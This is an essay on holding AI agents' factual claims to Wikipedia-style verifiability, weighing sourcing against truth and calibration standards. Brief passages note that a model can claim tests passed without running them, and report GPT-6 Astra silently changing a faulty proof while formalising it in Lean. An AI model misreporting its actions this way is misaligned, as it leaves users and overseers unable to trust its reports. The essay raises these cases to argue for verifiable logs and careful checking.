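# Requiring AI agents' factual claims to be attributable to reliable published sources

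## What does it mean for a claim to be attributable to a reliable published source?

Almost anyone can edit a Wikipedia article, so readers cannot judge it by its author's credentials. Wikipedia's editors therefore have a rule they call verifiability, which says that everything in an article must be attributable to a reliable, published source. A reader who doubts a statement can then check it against a published source.

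Readers of an AI agent's output are in a similar position. An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text) that takes several steps with tools, such as searching the web or running code, to complete a task. An agent that writes a market report or a summary of medical evidence may make dozens of factual claims, and readers can seldom tell from the prose alone which of them came from a document. Applying Wikipedia's rule to agents means adopting its terms, several of which have narrower or wider meanings than they seem to.

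### The parts of the rule

Wikipedia's verifiability policy, as worded in April 2024, requires all material in an article to be attributable. It requires an inline citation, which is a reference attached to a particular statement, only for quotations, anything that someone has challenged or is likely to challenge, and contentious material about people who are alive or recently dead.

A claim is **attributable** if a source that directly supports it exists, whether or not anyone cites that source. Wikipedia's no original research policy, a companion rule that keeps editors' own findings and theories out of articles, gives the example that the capital of France is Paris. This needs no footnote because nobody is likely to object to it and everybody knows that sources for it exist. Under the policy, the source may be anywhere in the world, in any language, online or not, and an article with no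 references can comply in full. An agent that searches the web and finds no source has not shown that a claim is unattributable, because the source may be a book that nobody has scanned.

A claim is **attributed** if it carries a citation, whether or not the cited source supports it. The Paris sentence is attributable but not attributed, because it has no citation. A false statement with an irrelevant footnote is attributed, even though there may be no reliable source that supports it.

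Wikipedia's wording has become more precise about the difference. An older text of the policy, which survives on Wikipedia's WikiFundi page on verifiability, let editors remove material that "needs a source but does not have one". The 2024 text instead uses "needs an inline citation". The change matters because every statement needs a source under the rule, but only some need a footnote.

A **reliable** source has a reputation for checking facts and suits the claim at hand. A newspaper might be reliable for an election result but not for the side effects of a drug. Reliability describes a source's track record, so a reliable source can still be wrong on a given point.

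**Published** means available to the public in some form. The 2024 policy counts documents in open archives and even publicly visible inscriptions, such as those on tombstones. An editor's memory of an event or a private email does not qualify. A source such as an article behind a paywall or a rare book that only one museum holds qualifies even if it is expensive or hard to access.

A source **directly supports** a claim if it states the claim explicitly. Suppose a local history records that a factory closed in 2009 and that the town's population then fell. It directly supports both facts, but not the claim that the closure caused the fall. Editors may not infer such a claim themselves, whether from one source or by combining two. A March 2026 mirror copy of Wikipedia's explanatory page on "directly supports" quotes the requirement and its definition in the same words as the 2024 policy.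 This suggests that this part of the rule has not changed, although explanatory pages can be out of date.

The last part is the **burden of proof**, which falls on whoever adds a claim or restores it after it was removed. The editor meets this burden by citing a reliable source that directly supports the claim. Until then, anyone may remove the claim, or mark it "citation needed" as an interim step. Once an editor has offered a source in good faith, anyone who still wants to remove the claim must name a specific fault, such as that the source is unreliable or does not support the claim.

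This division of labour is sensible given the policy's broad sense of "exist". The person who adds a claim usually knows where it came from and can cite it in a few seconds, while a doubter could never finish proving that no source exists. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, took a hard line in a 2006 message that the policy still cites: "Zero information is preferred to misleading or false information". Editors are more lenient in practice. The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's community newspaper, mentioned 1.6 million "citation needed" tags in a light-hearted summary of an editors' debate, which is good enough for an order of magnitude. Many of the tagged statements may well be attributable, since a tag means only that somebody has asked for a source and nobody has yet supplied one.

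### "Verifiability, not truth"

The policy page used to put this more bluntly: "the threshold for inclusion is verifiability, not truth". According to *Verifiability, and truth*, an essay by Wikipedia contributors, "threshold" meant a minimum. Material without a reliable source stayed out even if it was true, and material with one still had to pass other tests, such as receiving space in proportion to its support among sources. The wording alarmed outsiders, according to Wikipedia's essay on "verifiable but not false", because it sounded as though the encyclopedia did not mind being wrong.

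In 2012, Wikipedia's editors held a request for comment, a formal discussion open to the whole community, on the opening of the verifiability policy. The three administrators who closed it found a consensus for a new lead section. They did not decide whether to keep the phrase "verifiability, not truth", and recommended that the community continue discussing it. By April 2024, the phrase appeared on the policy page only in a footnote about earlier wording. Under the main text, even editors who are sure something is true can now add it only if a reliable source has published it.

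The newer sentence means much the same as the earlier one, but it no longer appears to set truth against verifiability. It is also aimed at editors who feel certain, since they are the most likely to skip the step.

*Verifiability, and truth* argues that a change of wording is not enough and proposes a stronger rule, under which editors would also check that their sources are correct, if need be by looking up the sources' own sources. The essay on "verifiable but not false" adds that five reliable sources repeating an error do not justify repeating it again. Both texts are opinion and do not bind editors as policy does. In *The Truth of Wikipedia*, Tkacz (2012) went further. He disputed the common view that Wikipedia had replaced truth with neutrality, and argued that there is "no escaping" truth.

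### One bridge, several claims

To see how these properties differ, suppose a road bridge is 412 metres long and nobody has yet published its correct length.

An agent works out the length from its operator's private drone photographs and gets 412 metres. The claim is true but not attributable, because the photographs are private. A measurement from a published map with a scale bar would be less clear-cut, because Wikipedia's no original research policy permits a straightforward reading of a published map or chart if editors agree that the technique is sound.

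Suppose a reputable regional newspaper printed the length as 421 metres because a reporter swapped two digits. A second agent repeats the figure and cites the newspaper. Its claim is false, even though it is attributable, attributed and directly supported by the cited source.

A third agent also writes 421 metres, but cites a tourist board's page that describes the view from the bridge and never mentions the bridge's length. The claim is attributed, but the cited page does not support it. The claim is still attributable because the newspaper article gives that figure. An editor could therefore correct the citation without changing the sentence, although the figure would still be wrong.

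A fourth agent has the drone measurement but cites the tourist page for it. This may be the most deceptive case, because the number is right and has a footnote, but no published source supports it. A reader who does not open the link cannot tell.

Some months later the highway authority publishes its own survey, which gives 412 metres. The first agent's sentence still has no citation, but it is now attributable because the published record has changed, even though the bridge and the sentence have not.

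| Claim | True | Attributable | Attributed | Supported by its citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 412 m, from private photographs | Yes | No | No | No citation |
| 421 m, citing the newspaper | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 421 m, citing the tourist page | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 412 m, citing the tourist page | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 412 m, uncited, after the survey appears | Yes | Yes | No | No citation |

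Before the survey appears, the rule excludes the correct figure and would allow the wrong one, though it does not require anyone to print it. Wikipedia's policy lets editors agree to leave out verifiable material. An agent that had both the photographs and the newspaper article could likewise withhold the claim or tell the reader that it found no adequate source.

### Primary, secondary and tertiary sources

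The newspaper and the highway authority's survey differ in how directly they document the bridge. Librarians and historians classify sources by this directness, and Wikipedia has adopted their terms.

A **primary source** is the original record of an event or finding. A paper in which researchers report their own experiment is a primary source for that experiment's outcome. A **secondary source** reports, interprets or combines primary sources. An example is a review article that analyses the research papers in a field. A **tertiary source**, such as an encyclopedia, is compiled mainly from secondary sources. Wikipedia classifies itself as a tertiary source and does not allow its articles to be used as sources for one another.

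The boundaries between primary, secondary and tertiary sources are not always clear. eCampusOntario's *Primary, Secondary & Tertiary Sources*, a chapter of a student textbook, lists survey articles as tertiary, although a survey article and a review article can be much the same thing. Wikipedia's no original research policy also classes breaking news as primary because it is so close to the event, whereas a news report about someone else's study is secondary for that study. A source's label depends on the claim it is used to support. For example, a military historian's book on the Second World War may be secondary for claims about the war and primary for claims about the author's own service in it.

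Wikipedia prefers secondary sources for most purposes. Editors may use a primary source only for plain descriptive statements that any educated person could check against it without specialist knowledge, and any interpretation must come from a secondary source. Under the same policy, however, a primary source is generally the best source for its own contents, better than someone else's summary. These two preferences can conflict for an agent, since a summary is often easier to find and read than the original.

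### Where an agent's claims come from

Wikipedia editors have usually just read something when they add a sentence. An AI agent's sentence can have several origins, and readers can't tell from the text which one it has.

One source of a model's claims is its training, during which software adjusts the model's parameters (billions of numbers or more) until the model predicts text well. Afterwards, the model can complete a sentence about the capital of France without looking anything up. What a model can state from its training alone is its **parametric knowledge**. This knowledge usually comes without a record of the documents behind it, because many texts have each slightly changed the same numbers. If a user asks for a source, the model can write a reference from memory, but that reference is also generated text. It may be correct, it may name a real work that does not contain the claim,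 or it may name a work that does not exist. Parametric knowledge also ends roughly where the training data ends, unless developers train the model further.

**Retrieval-augmented generation** is a method in which a system fetches documents before writing its answer so that it can draw on them. In a simple version, the system turns the user's question into a search over some collection, such as the web or a company's files. It adds the handful of passages it finds to the model's input alongside the question, and the model writes an answer from both. The model's parameters don't change. It has new text to read, as a student does in an open-book exam.

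The method helps with attribution because it uses a particular document, with a title and often a link that a reader can open. It does not guarantee that the answer follows the document. The model can misread a passage, or fill a gap from its training without showing that it has done so.

A basic retrieval system searches once and answers, while an agent can read the results, decide that they are inadequate and search again. Asked about the bridge, an agent might find the newspaper article, look for an official survey to confirm it, and run code to convert metres into feet. The paragraph it then writes might contain one figure from a page, another from the calculation and a remark about the bridge's style from parametric knowledge.

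Whether a claim is attributable does not depend on whether the agent looked it up. The statement that Paris is the capital of France is attributable even when the agent has looked nothing up. A sales figure that the agent has just read in its user's private inbox is not attributable, because nobody has published it. Looking things up does make it easier for the agent to meet the burden of proof, since it then has a document it can name.

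## Why ask for sources instead of asking for truth?

In the bridge example, the sourcing rule kept out the correct length and would have let in the wrong one. Readers presumably care more about how long the bridge is than about what a newspaper printed, so it is reasonable to ask why developers shouldn't simply require agents to tell the truth. There are at least three standards that they could set for an agent's factual claims:

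- Sourcing: state a claim only if a reliable published source directly supports it.
- Truth: state a claim only if it is true.
- Calibration: state what you believe, with as much confidence as the evidence justifies.

An agent that gives Paris as the capital of France meets all of these standards. When an agent's own conclusion differs from what the sources state, it can meet one standard while failing another.

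### Relying on other people's evidence

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig asked how a person can reasonably believe something without having the evidence for it. Most people, for example, believe that smoking causes lung cancer, though few have read the studies and even fewer could judge them. Hardwig's answer was that if A has good reasons to believe that B has good reasons to believe a claim, then A has good reasons to believe it too. This holds even if A has never seen B's evidence and would not understand it.

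Hardwig argued that experts depend on one another in the same way. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have produced the result alone. He concluded that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group knows what such a paper reports. The person an expert relies on may in turn be relying on someone else, but Hardwig held that the chain must end with someone who has the evidence.

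The reader of an agent's report is in A's position, and the agent is in B's. If B were a human expert, the reader could consider B's qualifications and past work, and whether B had colleagues who would object to a mistake. The reader has less evidence for judging an agent, and even a track record soon goes out of date. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company was still updating GPT-5 Instant in October 2025 and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. What users had learned about when to trust that model may not hold for its successors.

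A citation lets the reader rely on somebody other than the agent. Suppose an agent writes that a drug raises the risk of stroke and cites a review in a medical journal. A reader who cannot judge the clinical trials can still open the review, check that it states what the agent claims, and rely on the journal's reputation. Until somebody opens it, the reader still depends on the agent to have chosen the source well and read it correctly.

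A sourcing requirement is also easier to enforce. Two people who disagree about whether the drug causes strokes can usually agree about whether the review says it does. An auditor can therefore check an agent's report line by line without first settling a medical dispute. Wikipedia needs this kind of checking because strangers with opposing views edit the same page, and AI developers need it because agents write far more than subject experts could check.

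I think judging whether a source is reliable still depends on judging truth, because a newspaper can only deserve its reputation for checking facts if somebody has compared its stories with the facts. Asking for sources is still more practical, because people can argue about a newspaper's record once, before they know which side of some later dispute its reporting will support, instead of arguing about each claim as it comes up.

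### Requiring the truth

Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argued for a truth standard in *Truthful AI* (2021). They wrote that society could hold AI systems to more precise standards of truthfulness than it applies to people, and could raise those standards over time.

"Truthful AI" (2021) distinguishes truthfulness from honesty. An honest system states only what it believes, so it may state falsehoods in good faith, while a truthful system avoids stating falsehoods, whatever it believes. Outsiders can assess truthfulness by checking a system's statements against the facts, without working out what the system believes or whether it has beliefs.

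The instruction "cite a source" is easier to follow directly than "say only what is true", because people and machines can learn what is true only through evidence. A rule that punished every falsehood would also punish unavoidable mistakes. Evans and colleagues therefore proposed that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that were unacceptably likely to be false and that the system could feasibly have recognised as such.

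The truth standard reverses the results under the sourcing rule in the bridge example. The agent that cites the newspaper for 421 metres has made a false claim, and was probably negligent if it also had the drone photographs. The agent that gives 412 metres without a source has met the standard.

Under a truth standard, someone has to judge which statements are true. Evans and colleagues suggested institutions that would evaluate systems before and after release, but worried that political interests could capture such a body and use it for censorship and propaganda, for example by ruling that true but unwelcome statements are false. A government could also capture a list of reliable sources, but citations give a suspicious reader more evidence that this has happened. A reader who sees that every citation leads to a government website can look elsewhere. If a regulator enforcing a truth standard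 frightened a developer into removing a true statement, nothing in the agent's answer would reveal the omission.

### Matching confidence to evidence

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution that describes how it wants its Claude models to behave. The company asks Claude to sincerely assert only what it believes to be true, to acknowledge when it does not know something, and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. These norms cover only sincere assertions, so a persuasive essay or role-play that a user has requested does not count as a lie.

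Calibration has an exact meaning in statistics. Take all the claims that a speaker makes with 80% confidence. If the speaker is calibrated, about 80% of those claims are true, and the same match holds at every other level of confidence:

P(claim is true | stated confidence is p) = p

Anthropic wants Claude's confidence to follow the evidence and sound reasoning, even where this conflicts with the positions of official scientific or government bodies. An official position is usually strong evidence, but it does not settle the question. Suppose a health agency has not yet revised its advice after several large trials produced evidence against it. A calibrated agent could say that the advice is probably out of date. Under Wikipedia's rule, an agent could report the trials and the advice, but could not conclude that the agency was wrong until a reliable source had done so.

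A reader cannot check an agent's calibration from a single answer. An agent that was 80% confident and wrong may still have been perfectly calibrated. To check, the reader would need a large number of the agent's claims and the correct answers to them. A calibrated agent can also be useless. For example, an agent that answers "fifty-fifty" to every yes-or-no question is calibrated if half of the correct answers are yes.

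### What OpenAI asks of its models

Developers can combine elements of all three standards, as OpenAI does in its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave. For factual questions, the October 2025 text calls for "evidence-based information from reliable sources", with emphasis on the positions that have the strongest scientific support. When there are several significant views, the model should describe them fairly, with citations "when appropriate", and give each one attention in proportion to its acceptance and evidence. Wikipedia's editors weigh conflicting sources in a similar way.

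Elsewhere in the same document, OpenAI applies the truth standard directly by instructing the model to ensure that all its factual claims about the world are correct. OpenAI adds that when the model lacks confidence, it should use a tool to find out more, hedge, or explain that it cannot give a confident answer, and it should omit uncertain details that the answer does not need.

OpenAI ranks a model's possible responses from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. Wales's preference for no information over false information fits this order. But a model must respond before its answer is shown to be right or wrong, so it cannot choose a response from the ranking alone.

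OpenAI attaches no numbers to the ranking. As an illustration, suppose the five outcomes score 2, 1, 0, −1 and −6 points. A model with probability p of being right can then expect:

- 2p − 6(1 − p) = 8p − 6 points from a confident answer
- p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points from a hedged answer
- 0 points from no answer

With these scores, the model should stay silent when p is below 50%, hedge between 50% and about 83%, and answer plainly above that. A harsher penalty for confident errors, which would make sense for medical questions, raises the upper threshold. The calculation is only useful if the model's estimate of p is roughly right.

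None of this requires the model to have a source for every claim. OpenAI marks one answer as compliant even though it names Canberra as the capital of Australia without a citation. It also accepts an answer saying that "estimates suggest" over 100 species of megafauna (very large animals) went extinct during the last ice age, without saying whose estimates. It marks "127 species" as a violation because a model that is uncertain about a number should round it. A Wikipedia editor might well reverse the two verdicts on species counts, since the vague estimate would need a citation as soon as anyone challenged it, while 127 would be acceptable if a reliable source gave that figure.

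In OpenAI's examples, the model cites sources when an answer depends on current or specialised data. When asked for Paraguay's population, the model searches the web and names the statistics site Worldometer and the United Nations data behind the figure. When asked about scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test, it cites the annual report of the College Board, which runs the test.

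The standards in the Model Spec are also defaults, which other people can change. OpenAI gives each instruction a level of authority. Objectivity, honesty and factual accuracy have "user" level authority, so an explicit instruction from a user, or from a developer who builds a product on the model, can override them. The advice on expressing uncertainty has the next level down, so context alone can override it. A user can get made-up government statistics for a satirical article. A developer can have the model argue against affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the product's users may not know that the developer has changed the default.

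OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that the requirement for explicit instructions keeps any change in factual stance transparent. The change is transparent to whoever writes the instruction, but less so to the person reading the answer. For its own products, such as ChatGPT, OpenAI has promised never to intentionally compromise objectivity through its system messages (instructions it adds to a conversation).

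Developers can also use the same freedom to tighten the defaults. A company building a medical research agent could instruct the model to make no factual claim without a citation that directly supports it. The Model Spec is therefore compatible with a sourcing rule, although it does not contain one.

OpenAI has since revised the document. In August 2026 it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. On 29 October 2026 it announced, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, a larger reorganisation around five values. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, one of these is honesty and transparency, which includes being open about what the model does and does not know.

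The defaults on factual claims seem much the same in this revision. Objectivity remains one of the firmer criteria, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). Users and developers can still ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one merely because it predicts the user would like it. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found the hierarchy of instructions "fundamentally unchanged". He thought the contrast with Anthropic had, if anything, widened, because OpenAI still relies on rules of action while Anthropic emphasises character. Both companies' documents are statements of intent, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully match its document.

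### When the agent and its sources disagree

Suppose first that the reliable sources are wrong and the agent has good grounds to think so. This could happen with an AI Scientist, the term used in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) for a system that forms and tests hypotheses. An early one, Adam, studied yeast genes. It selected experiments that would discriminate between competing hypotheses, ran them with laboratory robots, and used the results to revise the probability of each hypothesis. Imagine that a successor to Adam repeats an experiment many times and finds that a gene does not have the function given in the reference works.

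The sourcing standard does badly here. The agent can leave out the textbook claim, but it cannot report its own finding because nobody has published it. The truth standard would allow the finding if it is correct, but the agent cannot be sure that it is. Calibration does best because the agent can report what the reference works state, what its own experiments showed, and how confident it is that the reference works are wrong.

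Wikipedia can reasonably exclude new findings because researchers can publish them elsewhere, but an AI Scientist's purpose is to produce them. Making the evidence public would partly solve this problem. King calls for such systems to have complete provenance, a full record of where their data and conclusions came from. Other scientists could check a published record, and if a reputable journal then reported the result, the claim would become attributable, just as the bridge's length did after the official survey.

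Now suppose the agent is wrong and the sources would have corrected it. A user asks for the maximum daily dose of a painkiller, and the agent's parametric knowledge gives a figure twice the one on the official label.

When an agent has the wrong figure for a drug's dose, the sourcing standard does best, because the agent must look for a passage that states the dose and will find a different figure on the label. Under the truth standard, the answer can rightly be faulted afterwards, since the agent could easily have looked up the label. But an instruction to tell the truth would not have prevented the error if the agent had no reason to suspect it. Calibration helps if the agent is unsure, since it will then hedge or search, but an agent that is confident in the wrong figure will state it confidently.

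When an agent's answer differs from the one in published sources, it has to decide which is more likely to be right, but the cases where it is right can look the same to it as the cases where it is wrong.

A simple model shows what this depends on. Let a be the probability that the agent is right about claims of a certain kind, and s the probability that the sources are. Assume that their errors are independent, and consider only the disagreements in which one of them is right. The probability that it is the agent is then:

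a(1 − s) / [a(1 − s) + s(1 − a)]

If the sources are right 95% of the time, the formula gives these results:

| How often the agent is right overall | How often it is right when it disagrees with the sources |
|---|---|
| 80% | 17% |
| 90% | 32% |
| 95% | 50% |
| 98% | 72% |
| 99% | 84% |

An agent that is right 90% of the time would still be wrong in about two-thirds of its disagreements with the sources. It should prefer its own answer only if it is more reliable than the sources on that kind of claim.

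Suppose such an agent overestimates itself and acts as though it were right 98% of the time. Over 1,000 claims, it will have 140 disagreements of this kind. If it always backs itself, it will be right in 45 of them, whereas following the sources would have made it right in 95, so its overconfidence loses it 50 correct answers. An agent can also lose correct answers by underestimating itself. If it really is right 98% of the time but always defers to the sources, it will have 68 such disagreements and lose 30 correct answers.

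The calibration standard therefore works well for an agent that knows its own reliability, and the sourcing standard limits the damage from one that does not. Overall accuracy is not enough to tell the two apart, because an agent can be right 98% of the time when most of its questions are as easy as the capital of France, and still be poor at judging when a medical label is mistaken. A developer has to go back over the agent's past disagreements with good sources on similar questions and check how often the agent was right.

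Assuming that a model's errors are independent of errors in the sources also makes both approaches look more reliable than they are. A model learns from published text, so it may have absorbed the same error as the sources. It would then find no disagreement between its own answer and the sources, and looking one up would only confirm the mistake.

The kind of evidence behind the agent's view also matters. King observes that nature, unlike people, does not try to deceive anyone. An agent that has run an experiment must handle noise and faulty equipment, but one that formed its view from web pages, or from a long argument with an insistent user, may have relied on someone who wanted to mislead it. A user who keeps arguing can change the agent's answer, but not the text of the label.

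For now, I would make sourcing the default for general-purpose agents and relax it only for kinds of claims where a developer has measured how often the agent is right when it disagrees with published sources. An agent with contrary evidence can withhold the published figure. If its developer allows, it can instead give that figure with its source and report its own result separately as unpublished.

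## Which of an agent's statements should need a source?

An agent that reports its own result as unpublished has made a statement without a published source, and most useful reports contain others like it. Suppose a city planner gives an agent a spreadsheet of empty flats and asks for a memo on housing. The memo will contain census figures, but also sums, details from the spreadsheet, things the planner mentioned in passing and some advice. Nobody has published most of this, so an agent that needed a published source for every sentence could not write the memo. The planner still needs some way to check it, and the right check depends on the kind of statement:

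| Kind of statement | Example from the memo | What can support it |
|---|---|---|
| Reported fact | The city has 200,000 residents | A reliable published source that states it |
| Common knowledge | Toronto is in Canada | Sources that exist, though the agent need not cite one |
| Calculation | There are four residents per dwelling | Sourced inputs and steps that anyone can repeat |
| Inference | The city is overcrowded | A source that draws the same conclusion, or sourced premises and reasoning that the agent marks as its own |
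| The agent's observation | The spreadsheet lists 312 empty flats | The file, and a log of the agent reading it |
| Information from the user | The council plans to sell a car park | The record of the conversation, which shows only that the user said so |
| Opinion | The council should build near the station first | The name of whoever holds the opinion, and support for any facts behind it |

Agents have to be careful about what they treat as common knowledge. Wikipedia's editors can omit a citation when nobody is likely to object, and if they misjudge this, one of the article's many readers may object anyway. An agent's answer often has a single reader, who may know less than the agent does. Some widespread beliefs are also false, such as the belief that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A sensible test would be to omit a citation only if most readers could spot an error for themselves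 and little would go wrong if they missed it. If an agent instead cites every obvious fact, readers are less likely to open the footnotes that matter.

### Arithmetic and new conclusions

Wikipedia is much more lenient about calculations than about inferences, though both go beyond what a source states. Its policy against original research bars any new conclusion that an editor draws from published material. If one source states A and another states B, an editor may write "A and B, therefore C" only if a reliable source has already made that argument about the article's topic.

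The policy illustrates this with a sentence about the United Nations. An editor could write that the UN's objective is to maintain peace, but that there have been 160 wars since its creation, which implies that the UN has failed. Another could write that there have been "only 160 wars", which implies that it has done rather well. Both versions use the same facts, and neither conclusion comes from a source.

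Routine calculations are acceptable if editors agree that the result is correct and reflects the sources fairly. Adding numbers, converting units and working out someone's age almost always qualify. Comparing statistics is harder, and editors should not compare figures from sources that used different methods.

In the housing memo, one source gives 200,000 residents and another gives 50,000 dwellings, which works out to four residents per dwelling. The planner can check the division in a few seconds, but the result is only meaningful if both sources cover the same area at about the same time. The agent must also describe the result correctly. If 5,000 of the dwellings are empty, there are about 4.4 residents per occupied dwelling, so "four people live in the average home" would be wrong.

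"The city is overcrowded" is a new conclusion. It depends on how large the dwellings are and how many people each should hold, which neither source covers. The average also doesn't show how people are distributed. It would still be four if half the dwellings held one person each and the other half held seven. An agent could cite a housing survey that calls the city overcrowded, but it could not infer this from the two numbers.

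The boundary is not always this clear. In Wikipedia's *No original research/Noticeboard/Archive 16* (2010), an editor asked about a planned wind farm whose average output other editors had calculated as 228 megawatts, and later as 230. One editor replied that, as a rule of thumb, a calculation stops being routine as soon as another editor raises reasonable questions about whether its results are legitimate. That seems right for the wind farm, since the answer depends on an assumption about how much the wind will blow. Agents often run much longer calculations, in which they choose which years to include or how to treat missing data. The support for these should include the data, the code and a list of the choices, so that somebody else can change one and see whether the answer changes.

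Wikipedia bans editors from drawing their own conclusions, and its readers want a summary of what others have established. The planner, however, may have asked the agent specifically to find out whether the city is overcrowded. An answer would be more useful than a refusal, provided that the agent cites both figures, names the standard of overcrowding it applied and makes clear that the conclusion is its own. It should put each citation directly after the figure it supports, because a footnote at the end of "the city has 200,000 residents and 50,000 dwellings and is therefore overcrowded" would suggest that a source had made the whole argument. A developer whose users cannot easily judge the reasoning, such as patients asking about drug interactions, might still prefer Wikipedia's ban.

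### Logs, conversations and opinions

Wikipedia bars editors from adding unsourced material from their own experience, because Wikipedia would then become the primary source for it. But an agent's own observations are often what the user needs. A programmer who asks an agent to fix a bug wants to know whether the program now passes its tests, and no publication will cover that.

A log can support an agent's claims about its own actions, such as "all 48 tests passed". It should record the exact command, the program's version, the time and the full output. The software that runs the agent's tools should write the log, because a language model can say the tests passed without having run any. Even a complete log shows only what happened. "The bug is fixed" is an inference from the log, since the tests may have passed because they were too easy.

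Logs are also usually private. The planner can open the spreadsheet and count the empty flats, but a resident who reads the memo on the council's website cannot. An agent writing for the public should therefore say that the figure comes from an unpublished council file.

The record of a conversation is weaker evidence because it shows what the user said, not whether it was true. If the planner mentions that the council will sell a car park, the agent can write "according to the planning department, the council intends to sell the car park". If the agent leaves out the attribution, it presents something the planner may have misremembered as fact in an official-looking document, which the next agent to read it might then cite.

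Wikipedia's verifiability policy treats opinions similarly. When sources disagree, editors name who holds each view in the sentence itself, and they attribute an opinion piece on a newspaper's blog to its writer. An agent's own recommendation likewise needs to be labelled as the agent's. No source can prove that the council should build near the station first, but if the agent adds "because land there is cheap", the planner can check that claim about land prices.

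### What a machine-checked proof supports

Mathematics may offer the best substitute for a reliable publication, because a proof contains the evidence for its own conclusion. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large set of results from an unreleased model. The company published many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. The results comprised 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

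Anyone can read these manuscripts, so they are published in Wikipedia's sense. But they are self-published, and Wikipedia usually accepts self-published material only as a source about its publisher. An agent following that rule could cite a manuscript for the claim that OpenAI reports a proof of a theorem, but not for the theorem itself, which it could assert only by relying on the proof.

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated the argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that all three came from a cluster without Lean proofs. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI also revised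 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. OpenAI had acknowledged that results without a Lean version might contain errors, so an agent should not treat all 722 as equally well supported.

A successful Lean check is strong evidence for the theorem as written in Lean, but it may be only weak evidence that the accompanying paper is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, whereas the original expression equals 1. When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change. Lean accepted the result as a valid proof of a true theorem, although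 the written proof was still wrong.

The same researchers found mismatches in OpenAI's earlier work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations that describe moving fluids. For example, one estimate in the paper requires four additional derivatives of a function, while the nearest Lean version requires five and so proves something weaker. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

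An agent that cites a Lean file therefore has to compare the theorem in the file with the sentence it wants to write. Lean cannot establish that a theorem is new or important, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* points out, so a claim of novelty needs a literature search. OpenAI also said that a single agent produced nearly every paper from a single prompt. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advised treating such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

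Sometimes the only source for a claim is an announcement. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics. Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decided what to do with it. An agent could properly write that OpenAI had announced a proof, but it had no basis for stating the result as a fact until outsiders could read the proof.

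### Picking out the checkable claims

Checking an agent's report starts with identifying which sentences contain something to check. A long report can contain hundreds of claims, so researchers have tried to automate this step. An early method, VeriScore (2024), gives a language model one sentence at a time. In response to a single prompt, the model classifies the sentence as containing a checkable claim or not, splits it into simpler claims, and rewrites them so that they make sense alone. The model returns either a list of claims or "No verifiable claim".

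Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, compared VeriScore with several other methods, including their own, Claimify. They counted a claim as factual if evidence could objectively establish it as true or false. Three annotators labelled 6,490 sentences from answers by Microsoft's Copilot chatbot and judged that 63% contained a factual claim. The annotators found this difficult, and their agreement in the first practice round was only 0.44 on a measure where 1 is perfect, though it rose to 0.72 in the final round.

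VeriScore found only 68% of the sentences that contained claims, but when it extracted a claim from a sentence, the annotators agreed 98% of the time that there was one. A method called DnD found nearly all of the sentences with claims, but correctly passed over fewer than 3% of the sentences with nothing to check. Claimify found 94% of the sentences with claims and correctly passed over 88% of the others. It first removes the uncheckable parts of a sentence, then looks for ambiguity, then splits what is left. If the context doesn't show which meaning the author intended, it extracts nothing.

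These numbers come from a single dataset, and the researchers were testing their own method against competing ones, but the gaps are large enough to matter for a sourcing rule. An auditor using VeriScore would have missed almost a third of the sentences that made factual claims, while one using DnD would have asked for evidence for greetings and advice. A report's score for how well its citations support its claims can therefore depend on which software counted them.

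Splitting a sentence can also change its meaning. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a podcast about electric vehicles, in which the host's free-market views clashed with John Smith's support for government regulations. A program might extract "John Smith supports government regulations". A fact-checker who found evidence that Smith opposes healthcare regulation could then mark the extracted claim as false, even though the original sentence was correct.

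The opposite error is also possible. Another of their examples begins with the sentence "Miller has been described as the architect of Trump's controversial immigration policies". If a program shortens this to "Miller has been described as an architect", a search might find a John Miller who designs buildings, and the checker would then approve the claim based on evidence about a different man.

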